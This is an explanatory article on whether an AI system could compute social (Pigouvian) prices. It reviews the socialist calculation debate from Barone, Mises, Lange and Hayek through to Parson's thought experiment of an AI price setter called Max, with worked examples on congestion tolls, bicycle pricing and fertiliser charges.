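# Could AI compute social prices for actions? What the socialist calculation debate says

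## What is a social price?

A social price is a charge or payment on an action, equal to the action's net cost or benefit to everyone except the person who takes it. A driver who slows down other traffic would pay for the delay. A landowner whose trees keep a neighbour's field from flooding would be paid for the protection. Economists have argued since about 1920 over whether any central body can set prices well, or do without them. This dispute is known as the socialist calculation debate, and asking whether a powerful AI system could compute social prices across a whole economy is a new form of it.

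### What ordinary prices do

An ordinary price rations scarce goods. In CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Supply and demand*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, second-hand books sell at $8. Below $8, more people want to buy than to sell, so some buyers go without or offer more. At $8, the market-clearing price, the two numbers match, and the books go to people prepared to pay at least that much. A person's willingness to pay is the most they would give up to get a benefit or avoid a harm. It depends on how much money they have as well as how much they want something, so a rich person with a passing wish for a good can outbid a poor person who needs it.

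People also learn from a price what their choices cost. When the US Navy blockaded the Confederate ports in 1861, the price of raw cotton in England rose to six times its earlier level. According to CORE Econ, English mills then cut output and turned to Indian cotton, farmers in India, Brazil and Egypt planted more cotton, and engineers built new machinery to process the Indian fibre. Nobody ordered them to do this. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek used tin to make the general point. He wrote that tin users need to know only that they must economise on tin, and that it makes no difference to them whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

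In a competitive market, the price also matches marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit. A firm keeps producing as long as one more unit brings in more than it costs to make, and stops when the two are equal. A buyer who pays the market price therefore covers what the extra unit cost its producer.

### Externalities and Pigouvian taxes

The producer's cost may leave out a lot, including externalities. An externality is an effect of an action on people who took no part in the decision, and no market price reflects it. In *Externalities*, the IMF economist Thomas Helbling gives the standard example of a polluter who weighs only its own costs and profits, while a home owner near the smokestack puts up with the smoke and other people pay higher medical bills. Externalities can also be good. For example, a company's research adds to a stock of knowledge that other firms use without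 paying. Left alone, markets produce too much of what has harmful externalities and too little of what has beneficial ones.

The effect counts only if prices don't already reflect it. A family that outbids another for a house leaves the losing family worse off, but the sale price already reflects what that family was willing to pay.

In 1920 the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou proposed that governments tax polluters and subsidise people whose actions benefit others. A Pigouvian tax or subsidy equals the marginal harm or benefit that an action causes to others. The person acting still decides, but now pays for the harm to others as well as their own costs.

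### One trip on a busy road

Suppose one more car joins a crowded road and delays 2,000 other drivers by 0.01 minutes each, or about half a second. None of them will notice, but together they lose 20 minutes. If a minute is worth $0.30 to them, the lost time is worth $6, which is the social price of the trip.

Now take two drivers thinking of making that trip. Each would bear $6 of private cost in fuel, wear and their own time.

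| | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the trip to the driver | $15 | $10 |
| Private cost | $6 | $6 |
| Cost of delay to others | $6 | $6 |
| Net gain to everyone | $3 | −$2 |
| Travels without a toll? | Yes | Yes |
| Travels with a $6 toll? | Yes | No |

Without a toll, both drivers go, because each gets more from the trip than it costs them. The second driver gains $4 by going and costs other people $6. With the toll, the second driver stays at home or finds another time or route, and the first driver still travels, as they should.

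The toll transfers money from the first driver to the public authority, so the payment itself is not a loss to society. The first driver still loses that money, and the delayed drivers get none of it unless the authority decides to pay them. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* describes a similar case, in which a tax on polluting banana plantations produces total gains larger than the plantations' loss but leaves the plantations worse off. A correct social price increases the total benefit to society but does not determine who should receive it.

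Governments routinely do this arithmetic. The US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a set of slides for applicants for federal transport money, multiplies minutes of delay by the number of people delayed and by the value of their time, which it puts at $21.80 an hour in 2024 dollars. A comparison table from California's transport department, Caltrans (2026), gives the state's figure as $16.45 an hour in 2021 dollars. The $0.30 a minute in the example is $18 an hour, which is between the two. The toll would be about $5.50 with California's figure and about $7.30 with the federal one, and neither would change what the two drivers ought to do.

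The UK Department for Transport's *TAG unit A5.4 marginal external costs* counts harm from air pollution, noise, accidents and road damage as well as delay. The values put on some of these harms depend far more on official choices than the value of time does. USDOT no longer recommends putting a money value on carbon dioxide, so the Caltrans table lists it at zero in the federal column and $48 a ton in the state column.

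The harm done by one more trip also depends on how many trips people are already making. Kansas State University's *Road Congestion Tax Example* gives figures for an imaginary road on which a minute is worth $0.10. Without a toll, 1,600 cars use the road, and one more would cost the other drivers $5.92. The right toll is $4.34, because at that price 1,400 cars travel and one more would do $4.34 of harm. A toll of $5.92 would be too high because it would cut traffic to roughly 1,325 cars. At that volume an extra car does less than $4 of harm, so the toll would turn away people who ought to travel.

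A price setter, meaning the AI system or the body running it that computes and announces prices, must therefore predict how people will respond as well as measure today's harm, or else find the right price by trial. It could post a toll, measure the traffic, recalculate the harm and post a new toll. With the Kansas State figures, the toll would be $5.92, then about $3.80, then about $4.50, and would then approach $4.34. But the US Federal Highway Administration's *Economics*, a primer on congestion charges, points out that people respond more in the long run, when they can move house or change jobs, so the right toll may shift during the search.

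The same primer has three other results that carry over to social prices in general. The best toll leaves some congestion in place, because clearing all of it would keep off drivers whose trips are worth more than the harm they do. The best toll also varies with the hour, since a flat toll deters people at times when they would delay nobody. Finally, it depends on what other roads charge. If a parallel road stays free, some drivers will divert and clog it, so the best toll on the priced road is lower. This dependence makes it hard to work out social prices one at a time.

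The effect of a social price also depends on which action is priced. Banana growers on Guadeloupe and Martinique used the pesticide chlordecone, which poisoned the soil and fishing grounds. A tax on bananas would have reduced the harvest but given growers no reason to switch pesticides. CORE Econ explains that a tax on chlordecone would have given them one. The government banned the chemical in 1993, but by then the pollution was likely to last for centuries.

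### Three jobs for a central system

Arguments about AI and planning often run together three different jobs. All three are possible on the crowded road.

A central body could order quantities, which here means deciding who drives. The Federal Highway Administration considers finding the low-value trips and prohibiting them, but concludes that a toll is much simpler. That is because the body would otherwise have to learn that one driver values the trip at $15 and the other at $10. With a toll, it needs neither number, because each driver decides whether the trip is worth the toll. For a whole economy, ordering quantities means telling every firm what it will receive and what it must deliver. To do that, the planner needs to know what each firm can make, from which inputs, and how much people want the result.

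The body could instead set every price, including the toll, the price of petrol and tyres, and the mechanic's wage. People and firms would then choose for themselves, and could use much of their local knowledge without reporting it to the body. The body would still need to find prices at which the amount of every good offered equals the amount wanted, and keep those prices up to date. To do that, it would need facts about resources, production methods and preferences, or good substitutes for them.

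The most modest job is to leave those prices to the market and add corrections. To set the $6 toll, the price setter doesn't need information about the cost of refining petrol, but it does need to find out what one more trip does to other people and how much they mind. Parson (2020), in *Max*, a thought experiment about an AI with unlimited computing power that runs the economy, considered all three jobs and found this one the most promising. It reduces the information the system needs, though Parson concedes that the saving is incomplete. Where one side of a bargain hides facts from the other, or a dominant seller inflates the price, the market price is a poor starting point and the system has to examine how that price came about.

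The jobs need different information, so an objection to one may not apply to another. Parson's objection to ordering quantities, for example, doesn't depend on missing data or slow computers. Even if the inputs and outputs matched perfectly, managers with some freedom of action could cut quality or skim off supplies, and nothing in the plan would reward them for doing better. Setting prices and letting firms keep their profits removes much of that problem. Similarly, an AI that could forecast the demand for bread in every town would help greatly with setting every price but hardly at all with correcting prices for noise, because there is no market for quiet from which the system could learn its value.

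Critics of central pricing have three main objections, and each applies differently to the three jobs. The knowledge objection is that the facts needed to set good prices are spread across many people, and nobody has all of them. The incentive objection is that these people often gain by misreporting what they know. The computation objection is that an economy has too many goods, and too many links between them, for anyone to work out the right prices in time, even with complete and honest data.

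All three objections apply even to the $6 toll. Sensors can measure the 20 minutes of delay, but the $0.30 is an average over people in very different situations. Heller, Johnen and Schmitz (2015), in *Congestion Pricing*, assume that each driver alone knows what their time is worth. They find that with a limited number of drivers, a single Pigouvian toll is not the best an authority can do, because it cannot know beforehand how much the drivers who turn up will value their time. The authority would do better to ask them, but it would then have to give them a reason to answer truthfully. The computation also grows when the toll on one road depends on the tolls on all the others.

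### Why the question has come back

The debate stalled for decades, partly because planned economies had failed and partly because each side was guessing about future computers. Parson gives three reasons to reopen it. Machine learning and computing hardware have advanced quickly. Data has become abundant, including indirect data from which a system can predict things it cannot observe, such as what a shopper will want. And large companies now use algorithms, rather than internal markets, to direct big internal operations and supply networks. The third reason is the most concrete evidence, but it covers only part of what computing social prices would require, because a company that plans its own deliveries is maximising its own profit and has no reason to count the delay its vans cause to other drivers.

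By 2026 legislators had also begun to apply corrective charges to AI itself. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, and that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit or attach conditions to their data-centre incentives. Pigou's argument supports such a tax, because people who live near the centres can face higher power and water bills that they did nothing to cause. Utilities already meter the electricity and water, but Faivre and Cen find it much harder to say how much of that use counts as AI. They also warn that the ideal rate, the marginal cost to outsiders, is often difficult to estimate. An AI price setter would have to make that estimate for every action it priced.

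## What did each side of the calculation debate argue?

The debate began with the two larger jobs, ordering quantities and setting every price. Its first participants argued about how officials in a state that owned all the land, factories and machines could tell a good production plan from a wasteful one.

### Barone's ministry

The Italian economist Enrico Barone worked out the mathematics in a 1908 essay. It later appeared in English in *Collectivist Economic Planning* (1935), a collection by Pierson, Mises and colleagues that Hayek edited. Barone imagined a ministry of production in a country without money. The ministry announces "equivalents", the rates at which people can exchange their work for goods and one good for another. People then choose what to consume and how much to save.

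Barone's ministry compares sets of rates by adding up gains and losses across people. It keeps adjusting the rates until the winners from any further change could no longer fully compensate the losers. Barone settled for this test after showing that no set of rates meets a stronger one, under which every change would hurt everyone. The $6 toll on the crowded road passes Barone's test. He treated the question of who should receive the money separately. Each citizen would get a share of the income from state property, under whatever rule the community chose.

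At the optimum, every good is made at the lowest possible cost and exchanges at a rate equal to that cost, which are also the conditions of free competition. Barone concluded that prices, wages, interest and rent would return under socialism with other names, and that people would waste public land if a ministry charged nothing for its use.

Solving the equations is harder than writing them down. Barone thought that a planning ministry could collect everyone's demands and balance them on paper if the amount of each input needed per unit of output stayed fixed, a gigantic but not impossible task. However, the cheapest combination of inputs depends on their prices and often on the size of the plant, and the ministry could find it only by building plants and seeing which ones failed. Barone therefore criticized socialists who hoped that planning would eliminate the waste of failed firms.

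### Mises on property and prices

The Austrian social scientist Otto Neurath wanted to do without both money and exchange rates. He thought a fully planned economy would be a "natural economy", in which planners compare physical quantities directly. The best-known reply was the economist Ludwig von Mises's *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920).

Mises conceded a good deal. A socialist state could hand out coupons for consumer goods and let people swap them, so that one cigar might come to trade for five cigarettes. It could even have money. Planners could also decide that they would rather have 1,000 hectolitres of wine than 500 of oil. But he argued that they could not work out the cheapest way to get the wine, for the following reasons:

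1. Rival methods of production use inputs in different proportions. One route for a new railway may need more iron and another more labour, so planners need a common unit to compare them.
2. The unit has to reflect what each input could have produced elsewhere. Tonnes and hours do not.
3. Money prices do reflect it in a market, because the owners of iron, coal and machines trade them, and each owner looks for the use with the greatest return.
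4. If the state owns all these goods, nobody trades them and they have no prices. The planners can only guess.

Many socialists hoped to use hours of labour as the unit of account. Mises objected with an example of two goods that each take ten hours of labour in total. The first needs eight hours of work plus two units of a raw material, and the second needs nine hours plus one unit, where each unit of the material takes an hour to produce. The goods have equal value when measured in labour hours, although the first uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce.

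Mises held that letting state firms charge one another would not help either, because no genuine price can form between a coal syndicate and the iron syndicate it supplies if the state owns both. If each syndicate owned its equipment, he argued, the system would no longer be socialism.

He allowed two exceptions. In an economy where nothing ever changed, planners could in principle continue the market's last arrangements. And state enterprises inside a market economy can calculate, because they buy and sell at prices that private owners have formed.

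Mises saw managers' motives as a related problem. Directors of large companies usually own shares or hope to, and may be able to pass on some of their influence to their heirs. The director of a nationalised firm has no such stake, and Mises thought bonuses would not replace it.

### Lange's trial-and-error board

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936–37 with *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*. In an introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises, Jacek Kochanowicz quotes Lange's proposal that the planning board put up a statue of Mises in its great hall to thank him for making socialists face the problem.

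Lange denied that a price has to come from trade between owners. What matters is that managers and households face terms they cannot alter and make their choices accordingly. The terms can start out wrong. In Lange's procedure the board begins with prices "chosen at random" and corrects them as it sees the results. Everyone follows a few rules:

- Households spend their income as they like and choose their own jobs.
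- Managers treat the posted prices as given and combine inputs in the cheapest way.
- Managers expand output until the marginal cost equals the posted price. Whoever runs the industry as a whole applies the same rule when deciding whether to add or close plants.
- The board raises the price of anything in short supply and lowers the price of anything in surplus.

A private firm under perfect competition would follow the same output rule, as Friedman points out in *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy*. The manager, however, follows it as an instruction.

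Suppose the good is bicycles. Across all the state's factories, the 600th bicycle of the month costs $80 to make, the 800th costs $100 and the 900th costs $110. The board doesn't know these costs and starts with a price of $80.

| Round | Posted price | Bicycles made | Bicycles wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | 600 | 960 | Shortage of 360 |
| 2 | $110 | 900 | 720 | Surplus of 180 |
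| 3 | $100 | 800 | 800 | Balance |

Lange's rule gives only the direction of each price change, not its size. The board could choose $100 by drawing a straight line between the first two results, which puts the point where supply equals demand two-thirds of the way from $80 to $110. Because the first two prices were wrong, 360 would-be buyers go without a bicycle in the first month, and 180 bicycles sit in a warehouse in the second.

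The board has found the market-clearing price just by counting bicycles, without learning anyone's costs or tastes. This impressed economists at the time. In *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, Boettke, Candela and Truitt quote the American economist Robert Heilbroner, a student in the 1930s, who recalled that Lange's board would only have to watch the stocks in its warehouses.

The board has to adjust the prices of all other goods in the same way at the same time. If the factories' orders create a shortage of steel, the board will raise the price of steel. If that adds $9 to the cost of making each bicycle, the right price for a bicycle rises from $100 to $105, at which the factories make 760 bicycles and people want 760. Lange assumed that prices would eventually settle, but whether they do is a separate mathematical question.

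Lerner (1937), in *Statics and Dynamics in Socialist Economics*, thought that other socialists were copying the outward signs of competition and missing its purpose. One of them, E. F. M. Durbin, wanted a plant that could not earn a normal profit to cut its output to the most profitable level. Lerner objected that society would then lose twice from a bad investment, first by having a less useful plant than it could have had and then by not using it fully. His own rule was that price should equal marginal cost everywhere. A shopper choosing between a shilling's worth of two goods is then choosing between equal amounts of society's resources. If price and marginal cost differ, the shopper may pick the good they like less because it is cheaper, even though it uses more of those resources. Pigouvian taxes have the same justification.

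Lerner's rule was also meant to improve on existing markets. A large private buyer of labour or materials often buys less than it could use, because buying more would raise the price of every unit it buys. A manager told to treat the price as given would ignore that effect. In the second part of his essay, Lange cited Pigou and argued that a socialist board could also account for externalities by including in its prices the costs that private firms leave out, such as damage to workers' health. That amounts to an early proposal for social prices, though Lange said little about how the board would measure the harms.

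### Hayek's replies

Hayek made his first objections before Lange's essay. In the closing chapter of the collection by Pierson and colleagues, he answered earlier writers who wanted to find prices by solving equations like Barone's. He granted that this was not logically contradictory, but he objected on the basis of the facts planners would need.

One difficulty was the number of goods. A machine's usefulness depends on its wear and location, so to use machines as economically as a market does, planners would have to treat almost every one as a separate good. Another difficulty was technical knowledge. Much of what an engineer knows is a way of thinking that produces new solutions when circumstances change, and an official cannot write that down in advance. Economists now call this tacit knowledge, know-how that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. Planners would also need constantly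 revised lists of what people would buy at every possible combination of prices.

Hayek expected that even with all this information, the planners would have to solve hundreds of thousands of simultaneous equations, and do so again at every moment. With the means available in 1935, solving them once would have taken more than a lifetime.

He also rejected trial and error, arguing that almost every price change would require hundreds of others, all of different sizes. And he doubted that "price equals marginal cost" was a clear instruction. If a factory has a machine that nobody will ever build again, the cost of wearing it out today is whatever it could have earned later. That depends on future prices, so two honest managers with different forecasts could follow the rule and get different answers.

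Durbin made a similar point, and Lerner replied that the only cure for poor foresight is better foresight. Hayek would have agreed, but he thought competition was needed to find out whose foresight was better. In a market, an owner who misjudges the machine's future loses money and eventually control of the machine, whereas in Lerner's system somebody has to notice the misjudgment and replace the manager.

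Hayek answered Lange in a 1940 article, *Socialist Calculation: The Competitive "Solution"*. He complained that Lange never specified how often the board would change its prices. He also pointed out that manufacturers make many machines, ships and buildings to order, so there is no stock to count. According to Kochanowicz's introduction to Mises, Hayek also argued in the article that, to check whether a manager had chosen the cheapest method, inspectors would have to work out the methods the manager had not chosen, and that it was unclear what would motivate managers to choose well or stop them from cheating.

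Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* followed in 1945. It focused on knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place, such as a shipper's knowledge that a freighter is about to sail half empty. The argument is strong against a planner who orders quantities, because the ship will have sailed by the time the news reaches the centre. It is weaker against Lange, whose managers could fill the ship themselves at the posted freight rate. But they could not offer the owner's usual last-minute discount, since only the board can change a price.

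Hayek's 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* goes further, arguing that nobody knows the cheapest method or the most wanted product until rivals compete to find them. The IEA (2024), a free-market think tank in London, describes the theme as competition as a trial-and-error process, which is close to Lange's own phrase. But Lange meant trying out prices for goods and methods that people already know, while Hayek meant trying out the goods and methods themselves. Lange's board can find a price that balances supply and demand for today's bicycle, but nobody under his rules grows rich by inventing a folding one or by undercutting the posted price with a cheaper frame.

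### Lange's computer

Lange promised a reply to the 1940 article that autumn. Kowalik (1987) writes in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society* that Lange did not give one until 1967. Kowalik thinks the most likely reason is that Lange was coming to favour a mixed economy with real markets. In 1945 Lange turned down a second edition of his book because it was too far from what he believed by then.

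Lange eventually replied in *The Computer and the Market*, written for a volume published in 1967. He wrote that if he were rewriting his old essay, his answer to Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins would be "so what's the trouble?" He argued that a computer could solve the equations in under a second, and he saw the market as a calculating device from before electronics. He accepted that some problems would be too large for any computer. His reply addresses the size of the calculation, but a computer still needs the demand lists and production recipes, and Hayek had written more about those than about the arithmetic.

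### Four claims under one name

People often call all of this "the calculation problem", which hides four different claims.

| Claim | Who pressed it | Main socialist answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without private trade in capital goods, their prices mean nothing | Mises | Lange: any terms that managers must take as given will do, if the board corrects them |
| Nobody can bring the necessary knowledge together | Hayek, from 1935 onwards | Lange: the board needs to see only shortages and surpluses |
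| Managers have no reason to plan well | Mises; Hayek in 1940 | Lange: give them rules to follow |
| The sums are too large | Hayek in 1935; Robbins | Lange: trial and error in 1936, a computer in 1967 |

Barone doesn't fully fit any row. He thought officials could do the sums if production methods never changed, but he doubted they could find the best methods. That doubt is closest to Hayek's later view of competition. Lange's answer on managers is the weakest of the four. He regarded bureaucracy as the real danger of socialism but left the subject to sociologists.

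The claims can fail separately. A faster computer does nothing for a manager's motives, and a perfectly loyal manager may still lack the facts.

### Who won?

For several decades, textbooks taught that Lange had won the theoretical argument. In their version, Mises declared socialism impossible, Barone had already shown that the equations exist, Hayek retreated to practical difficulties, and Lange resolved them with a trial-and-error procedure. Heilbroner recalled that people generally felt Lange had won decisively. By 1990, with the Soviet system collapsing, he had changed his mind and wrote that Mises was right.

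The economist Don Lavoie challenged the textbook version in *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985). As Boettke and colleagues explain, Lavoie thought the two sides were addressing different problems. Lange took the problem to be finding the prices that balance supply and demand for a given set of resources, methods and tastes. Mises and Hayek were asking how an economy copes when all of these keep changing and nobody has a full list of them. On this reading, Hayek was explaining Mises's position, and Lange solved a problem that neither Mises nor Hayek had thought decisive.

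Mises's text supports Lavoie's reading well. Mises conceded in 1920 that planners could manage an economy in which nothing changed, so showing that they could find a balance for fixed data does not refute him. But Lange's procedure does respond to change, one round at a time, and Lavoie's reading leaves open how well that procedure would have worked.

Later Austrian economists disagree about how Mises and Hayek fit together. Salerno, in *Why a Socialist Economy is "Impossible"*, separates them, arguing that Mises meant economic calculation under socialism is literally impossible, not just that socialism lacks decentralised knowledge. Huerta de Soto (2014), in *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution*, joins them, arguing that without private ownership and free enterprise people never create the dispersed information that coordinates a society. Others dissent from the whole revision. Boettke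 and colleagues, themselves Austrians, report that Duncan Foley argued in 2020 that the debate left out the social relations through which people organise production, and that computers could handle problems of the size Mises described.

The Soviet collapse doesn't settle the debate. Soviet officials coordinated the economy by command. Lange's rules required prices to rise during shortages and fall during surpluses, but the millions of official Soviet prices did not. The shortages that followed are strong evidence against dictating quantities, but much weaker evidence against a board that corrects its prices.

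### Is missing property the decisive objection?

In 2026 the economist Saifedean Ammous restated the property argument against AI planning, in a post that the Property and Freedom Society (2026) republished. He was responding to a claim in the *Financial Times* that a super-AI with access to every recorded transaction "would surely bury Hayek". Ammous replied that knowledge had never been the real problem. He argued that a computer cannot calculate with capital that nobody owns, however much data it has, because nobody profits from a good plan or suffers from a bad one. He contrasted Amazon, which plans successfully for hundreds of millions of workers, suppliers and customers, with tiny Estonia, where socialism failed.

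The property argument is logically too strong. Mises granted that planners might value an input by working out which needs would go unmet without it. He denied only that they could express these values in a common unit. But he also granted that consumer goods can have money prices, which provide that unit.

Suppose that with one tonne less steel, consumers would lose goods they would pay $500 for, and with one hour less labour, they would lose goods they would pay $20 for. A railway route that needs 1,000 tonnes of steel and 50,000 hours of labour then costs $1.5 million, and a rival route that needs 2,000 tonnes and 20,000 hours costs $1.4 million. The planner can choose the cheaper route even though nobody has ever sold steel. The $500 is a shadow price, meaning the gain in the planner's objective from having one more unit of a scarce resource. Barone's equations yield prices of this kind.

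A defender of Mises would ask where the $500 came from. To calculate it, the planner has to know every other use of steel, including uses that nobody has tried yet, and owners reveal these by bidding for steel with their own money. I find this a strong reply, but it is a claim about knowledge, as Huerta de Soto presents it. Ammous's version, which stresses gain and loss, is mostly a claim about incentives.

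Once the planner has the data, the property argument mostly reduces to these two problems. It is useful because it explains why they tend to occur together, since ownership gives people both a reason to find things out and the power to act on what they find.

Comparing Amazon with Soviet Estonia cannot separate them either. Mises had a good explanation for firms like Amazon, whose departments can keep useful accounts because they use prices from markets outside the firm. But besides private owners, Soviet Estonia also lacked, among other things, rival suppliers and managers who were free to choose their own methods.

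The argument has even less force against a system that leaves ownership and trade in place. If an AI posted every price but private owners kept their profits and losses, Ammous's complaint would mostly no longer apply. Mises's still would, because he required prices to form freely between owners, and a price for steel posted by an AI does not form that way.

If the AI only adds corrections, people still trade capital goods and pay for them in money, so both of Mises's conditions for calculation hold. A haulage firm that pays the $6 toll still buys its lorries at prices that buyers and sellers have agreed. It is at least as well placed to calculate as the state enterprises that Mises thought could do so inside a market economy.

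Part of Ammous's complaint still applies to the price setter. If it charges $9 when the right toll is $6, drivers bear the loss and the price setter, much like Mises's director of a nationalised firm, loses nothing.

Mises also considered a harm with no market price, a new waterworks that would spoil the beauty of a waterfall. The builder's accounts can include the lost tourist trade but not the lost beauty. Mises saw no great difficulty in this, because people who know how much they value the beauty can weigh it directly against the money. That may be enough for a town deciding on one waterworks, but a price setter that charges for millions of separate actions would have to assign the waterfall's beauty a monetary value.

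## How would an AI system set social prices?

Parson's thought experiment gives the fullest plan for an AI price setter, an imaginary system called Max. Parson considers Max in each of the three jobs (ordering quantities, setting every price, and correcting market prices) and explains why the first two are inadequate.

### What Parson assumes

Max can do any calculation that running an economy requires, for billions of people and perhaps even more goods, at practically no cost. The thought experiment therefore assumes away the computation objection and gives no evidence about whether that objection is right. Parson makes no such assumption about data, and considers data the weakest part of the process. People remain in control of Max, which is not a superintelligence with aims of its own.

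The other assumptions describe the society around Max:

- People choose for themselves what to buy. Parson values this freedom for its own sake, but Max also needs the choices as evidence of what people want.
- Goods are still scarce. Better technology cannot supply unlimited raw materials, or give everyone the things that people want because few others have them. People therefore still use money and have a limited amount to spend.
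- Many people still work, though perhaps far fewer than today.
- Firms still exist, with human or AI managers, and Max deals with them from outside.

### From orders to corrections

In the first design, Quantity Max, every firm receives a delivery schedule for its materials, machines and workers, along with a quota for its products. Parson rejects the design because managers could still serve their own interests. More detailed orders would limit this, but would also leave little reason to have managers. The design also wastes information. Shoppers pay prices, but there are no prices earlier in the supply chain from which a firm could learn what its inputs are worth elsewhere.

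Price Max sets the price of everything, including wages, and lets firms decide how to produce. That gives managers a reason to do better, provided firms keep enough of their earnings to care. In Parson's reading, Lange's board would have taxed away each firm's whole surplus. Max would also have to suppress black markets, since some buyers and sellers would prefer to trade at other prices.

For most goods, though, the right price is at or near the one a competitive market would reach anyway, and Price Max would need vast amounts of data just to reproduce it. Parson compares this to the Jorge Luis Borges story in which a man independently writes *Don Quixote* again.

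Pigovian Max therefore starts with the price the buyer and seller agree on, and adds a tax or subsidy where that price leaves something out. Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets*, which criticises Max by name, objects that such plans ignore how property, prices and profit generate information and guide innovation. This objection is fair against Quantity Max but, like Ammous's argument about property, it is much weaker against a system that leaves ownership and trade in place.

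### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a farmer wants one more tonne of fertiliser, which would add $640 to the value of the harvest. The field is flat and far from any river. Under Pigovian Max, the purchase would go like this:

1. The farmer and a dealer agree on $600, which just covers the dealer's costs.
2. Max estimates the harm to everyone else. Rain will wash a little of the fertiliser into streams, and Max puts the damage at $10.
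3. Before either side commits, the farmer's phone or the dealer's till shows the $10 charge and the total of $610.
4. The farmer accepts and pays. The dealer receives $600 and the treasury $10.

A second farmer has a field beside a river and would gain $670 from a tonne. Max estimates the damage to fishing and drinking water at $90, which brings the total price to $690, so the farmer doesn't buy it. This is the right result, because the tonne would have cost the dealer and the people downstream $690 between them, more than the farmer would have gained. As with the road toll, Max did not need information about anyone's private values or costs.

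The charge can also lead the two sides to renegotiate the price. If the dealer's costs were only $575, the dealer could offer the riverside farmer a price of $578. With the charge, the total would be $668, and the sale would be worth making.

Parson compares the adjustment to a sales tax, except that it varies from sale to sale, can be very large and can be a subsidy. Max would have to announce a subsidy before the buyer and seller start to bargain, or worthwhile sales could be lost. Suppose a clinic needs $50 for a flu jab, a patient will pay $40, and the protection to other people is worth $30. The jab is worth giving, but if the patient walks away at $50, neither side learns about the subsidy.

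Surcharges may have the opposite problem, because buyers who focus on the agreed price may react more strongly to a separate charge than to the same total shown as one number. Parson also mentions that people who expect Max to step in might rig the first price or bargain less hard.

### Supply chains, fixed limits and slow starts

Max could collect its charges along the supply chain, much as governments collect value-added tax, but it would charge each firm for the harm it adds instead of the value. Suppose that, for each tonne of fertiliser, the gas producer causes $15 of harm, the factory $45 and a riverside farmer $90, and each pays for its own part. If the first two pass on their charges, the dealer's price of $600 already includes $60 for earlier harm, so Max must charge the farmer only the $90. Charging at each stage also gives a cleaner factory an advantage over its rivals, which a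 single charge at the shop, based on the average tonne, would not do.

Imports need the same treatment, or buyers would escape the charges by shopping abroad. Parson suggests adjustments at the border like those governments have considered for greenhouse gases.

Some harmful actions involve no purchase. A farmer who pumps water from a private well buys nothing, so Max has no price to adjust. Parson concedes in a note that Max could price such withdrawals only if they became paid transactions. The crowded road presents the same problem. A petrol surcharge would cost a driver as much at midnight as at rush hour, so the road needs its own toll. Pigovian Max therefore covers less than a full system of social prices, which would apply to every action that affects others.

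For very harmful goods, such as fossil fuels, the right outcome may be for sales to fall steeply or stop. If Max imposed the full charge overnight, power stations and vehicles would lose their value long before they wore out. Parson would have Max raise the charge gradually, weighing the continuing harm against the disruption. The same issue arises when new scientific findings suddenly change the estimate of a harm. Governments could also regulate such goods directly, which would leave Max with less harm to price.

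Max can also work towards a fixed limit. Suppose the government limits the nitrogen entering a river to 500 tonnes a year. Max then adjusts the charge until farms stay within the limit at the lowest total cost. It no longer has to put a money value on a dead fish, though whoever chose the limit has in effect done so. This charge is a shadow price, equal to what farmers would gain from permission to release one more tonne.

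Tradable permits can do much the same without an AI. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2024) points out that a Pigouvian tax needs an authority with enough information to price the harm fairly accurately. With permits, the authority fixes the total allowed and trading sets the price. Max would have more to add where the harm depends on location, as with nitrogen, which does more damage per kilogram when spread beside a river than far from one.

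Parson lets the government decide how to spend the money, including whether to compensate the people downstream. Faivre and Cen note that a tax can also address harms indirectly, by raising public revenue, without making those responsible bear the full social cost.

### Sellers with market power

A market price can also be wrong because the seller has the power to raise it. Economists call the extra profit a rent. Some firms earn rents by keeping competitors out. Their methods are too varied to police, so Parson would have Max remove the rent that gives firms a reason to use them. Other firms, like water companies, have fixed costs so large that one supplier is cheaper than several. Max would leave these monopolies in place and limit their profits, as utility regulators do.

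But removing a monopolist's rent does not lower its price. Suppose a monopolist makes the most profit by charging $7 for something that costs $4 to make. If Max takes 90% of the profit, $7 is still the firm's best price, because a tenth of the largest profit is more than a tenth of any smaller one. People who would pay $5 still go without. To help them, Max has to lower the price, which requires knowing the firm's costs, so in these markets Pigovian Max ends up doing Price Max's job.

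Parson admits that the line between a rent and a normal return is open to dispute, since investors in risky businesses need higher returns. Parson also has no settled answer for online platforms that offer a free service in exchange for personal data, because the service has no price to correct.

### What data does each version need?

The three designs need much the same facts about the economy. The main difference is how they get them.

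| Data | Quantity Max | Price Max | Pigovian Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources, production methods and costs | Must gather | Must gather | Free from the market |
| What buyers want and would pay | Must gather | Must gather | Free from the market |
| Whether managers cut quality or divert supplies | Must gather | Needs much less | Needs much less |
| Facts that one side of a deal hides from the other | Must gather | Must gather | Must find |
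| Which profits are rents | Not needed | Can work out from cost data | Must find |
| How sales respond to a charge | Not needed | Can work out from demand data | Must predict or find by trial |
| Physical effects on outsiders | Must find | Must find | Must find |
| What those effects are worth to outsiders | Must find | Must find | Must find |

Most of the data is in the first two rows, and this is the data Hayek thought no planner could collect. A theorem helps explain why it makes sense to leave these rows to the market. According to *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), economists showed between 1974 and 1982 that competitive prices coordinate an economy with the smallest possible set of messages, among systems that reach efficient and voluntary outcomes while people keep their private information to themselves. The theorem requires a convex economy (roughly, one without thresholds or increasing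 returns) and no externalities, so it supports using market prices for the first two rows but not the last two.

Pigovian Max can avoid gathering the market's information itself only if prices remain informative when everyone knows that Max will adjust them, and Parson assumes they do.

Parson thinks the data for Price Max may also already exist, in factories' sensors and accounts and in the records companies use to predict purchases. Tacit knowledge is harder to collect. Parson assumes that sensors, penalties for false reports and rules that reward honesty would keep this problem manageable, but admits that others may dispute this assumption.

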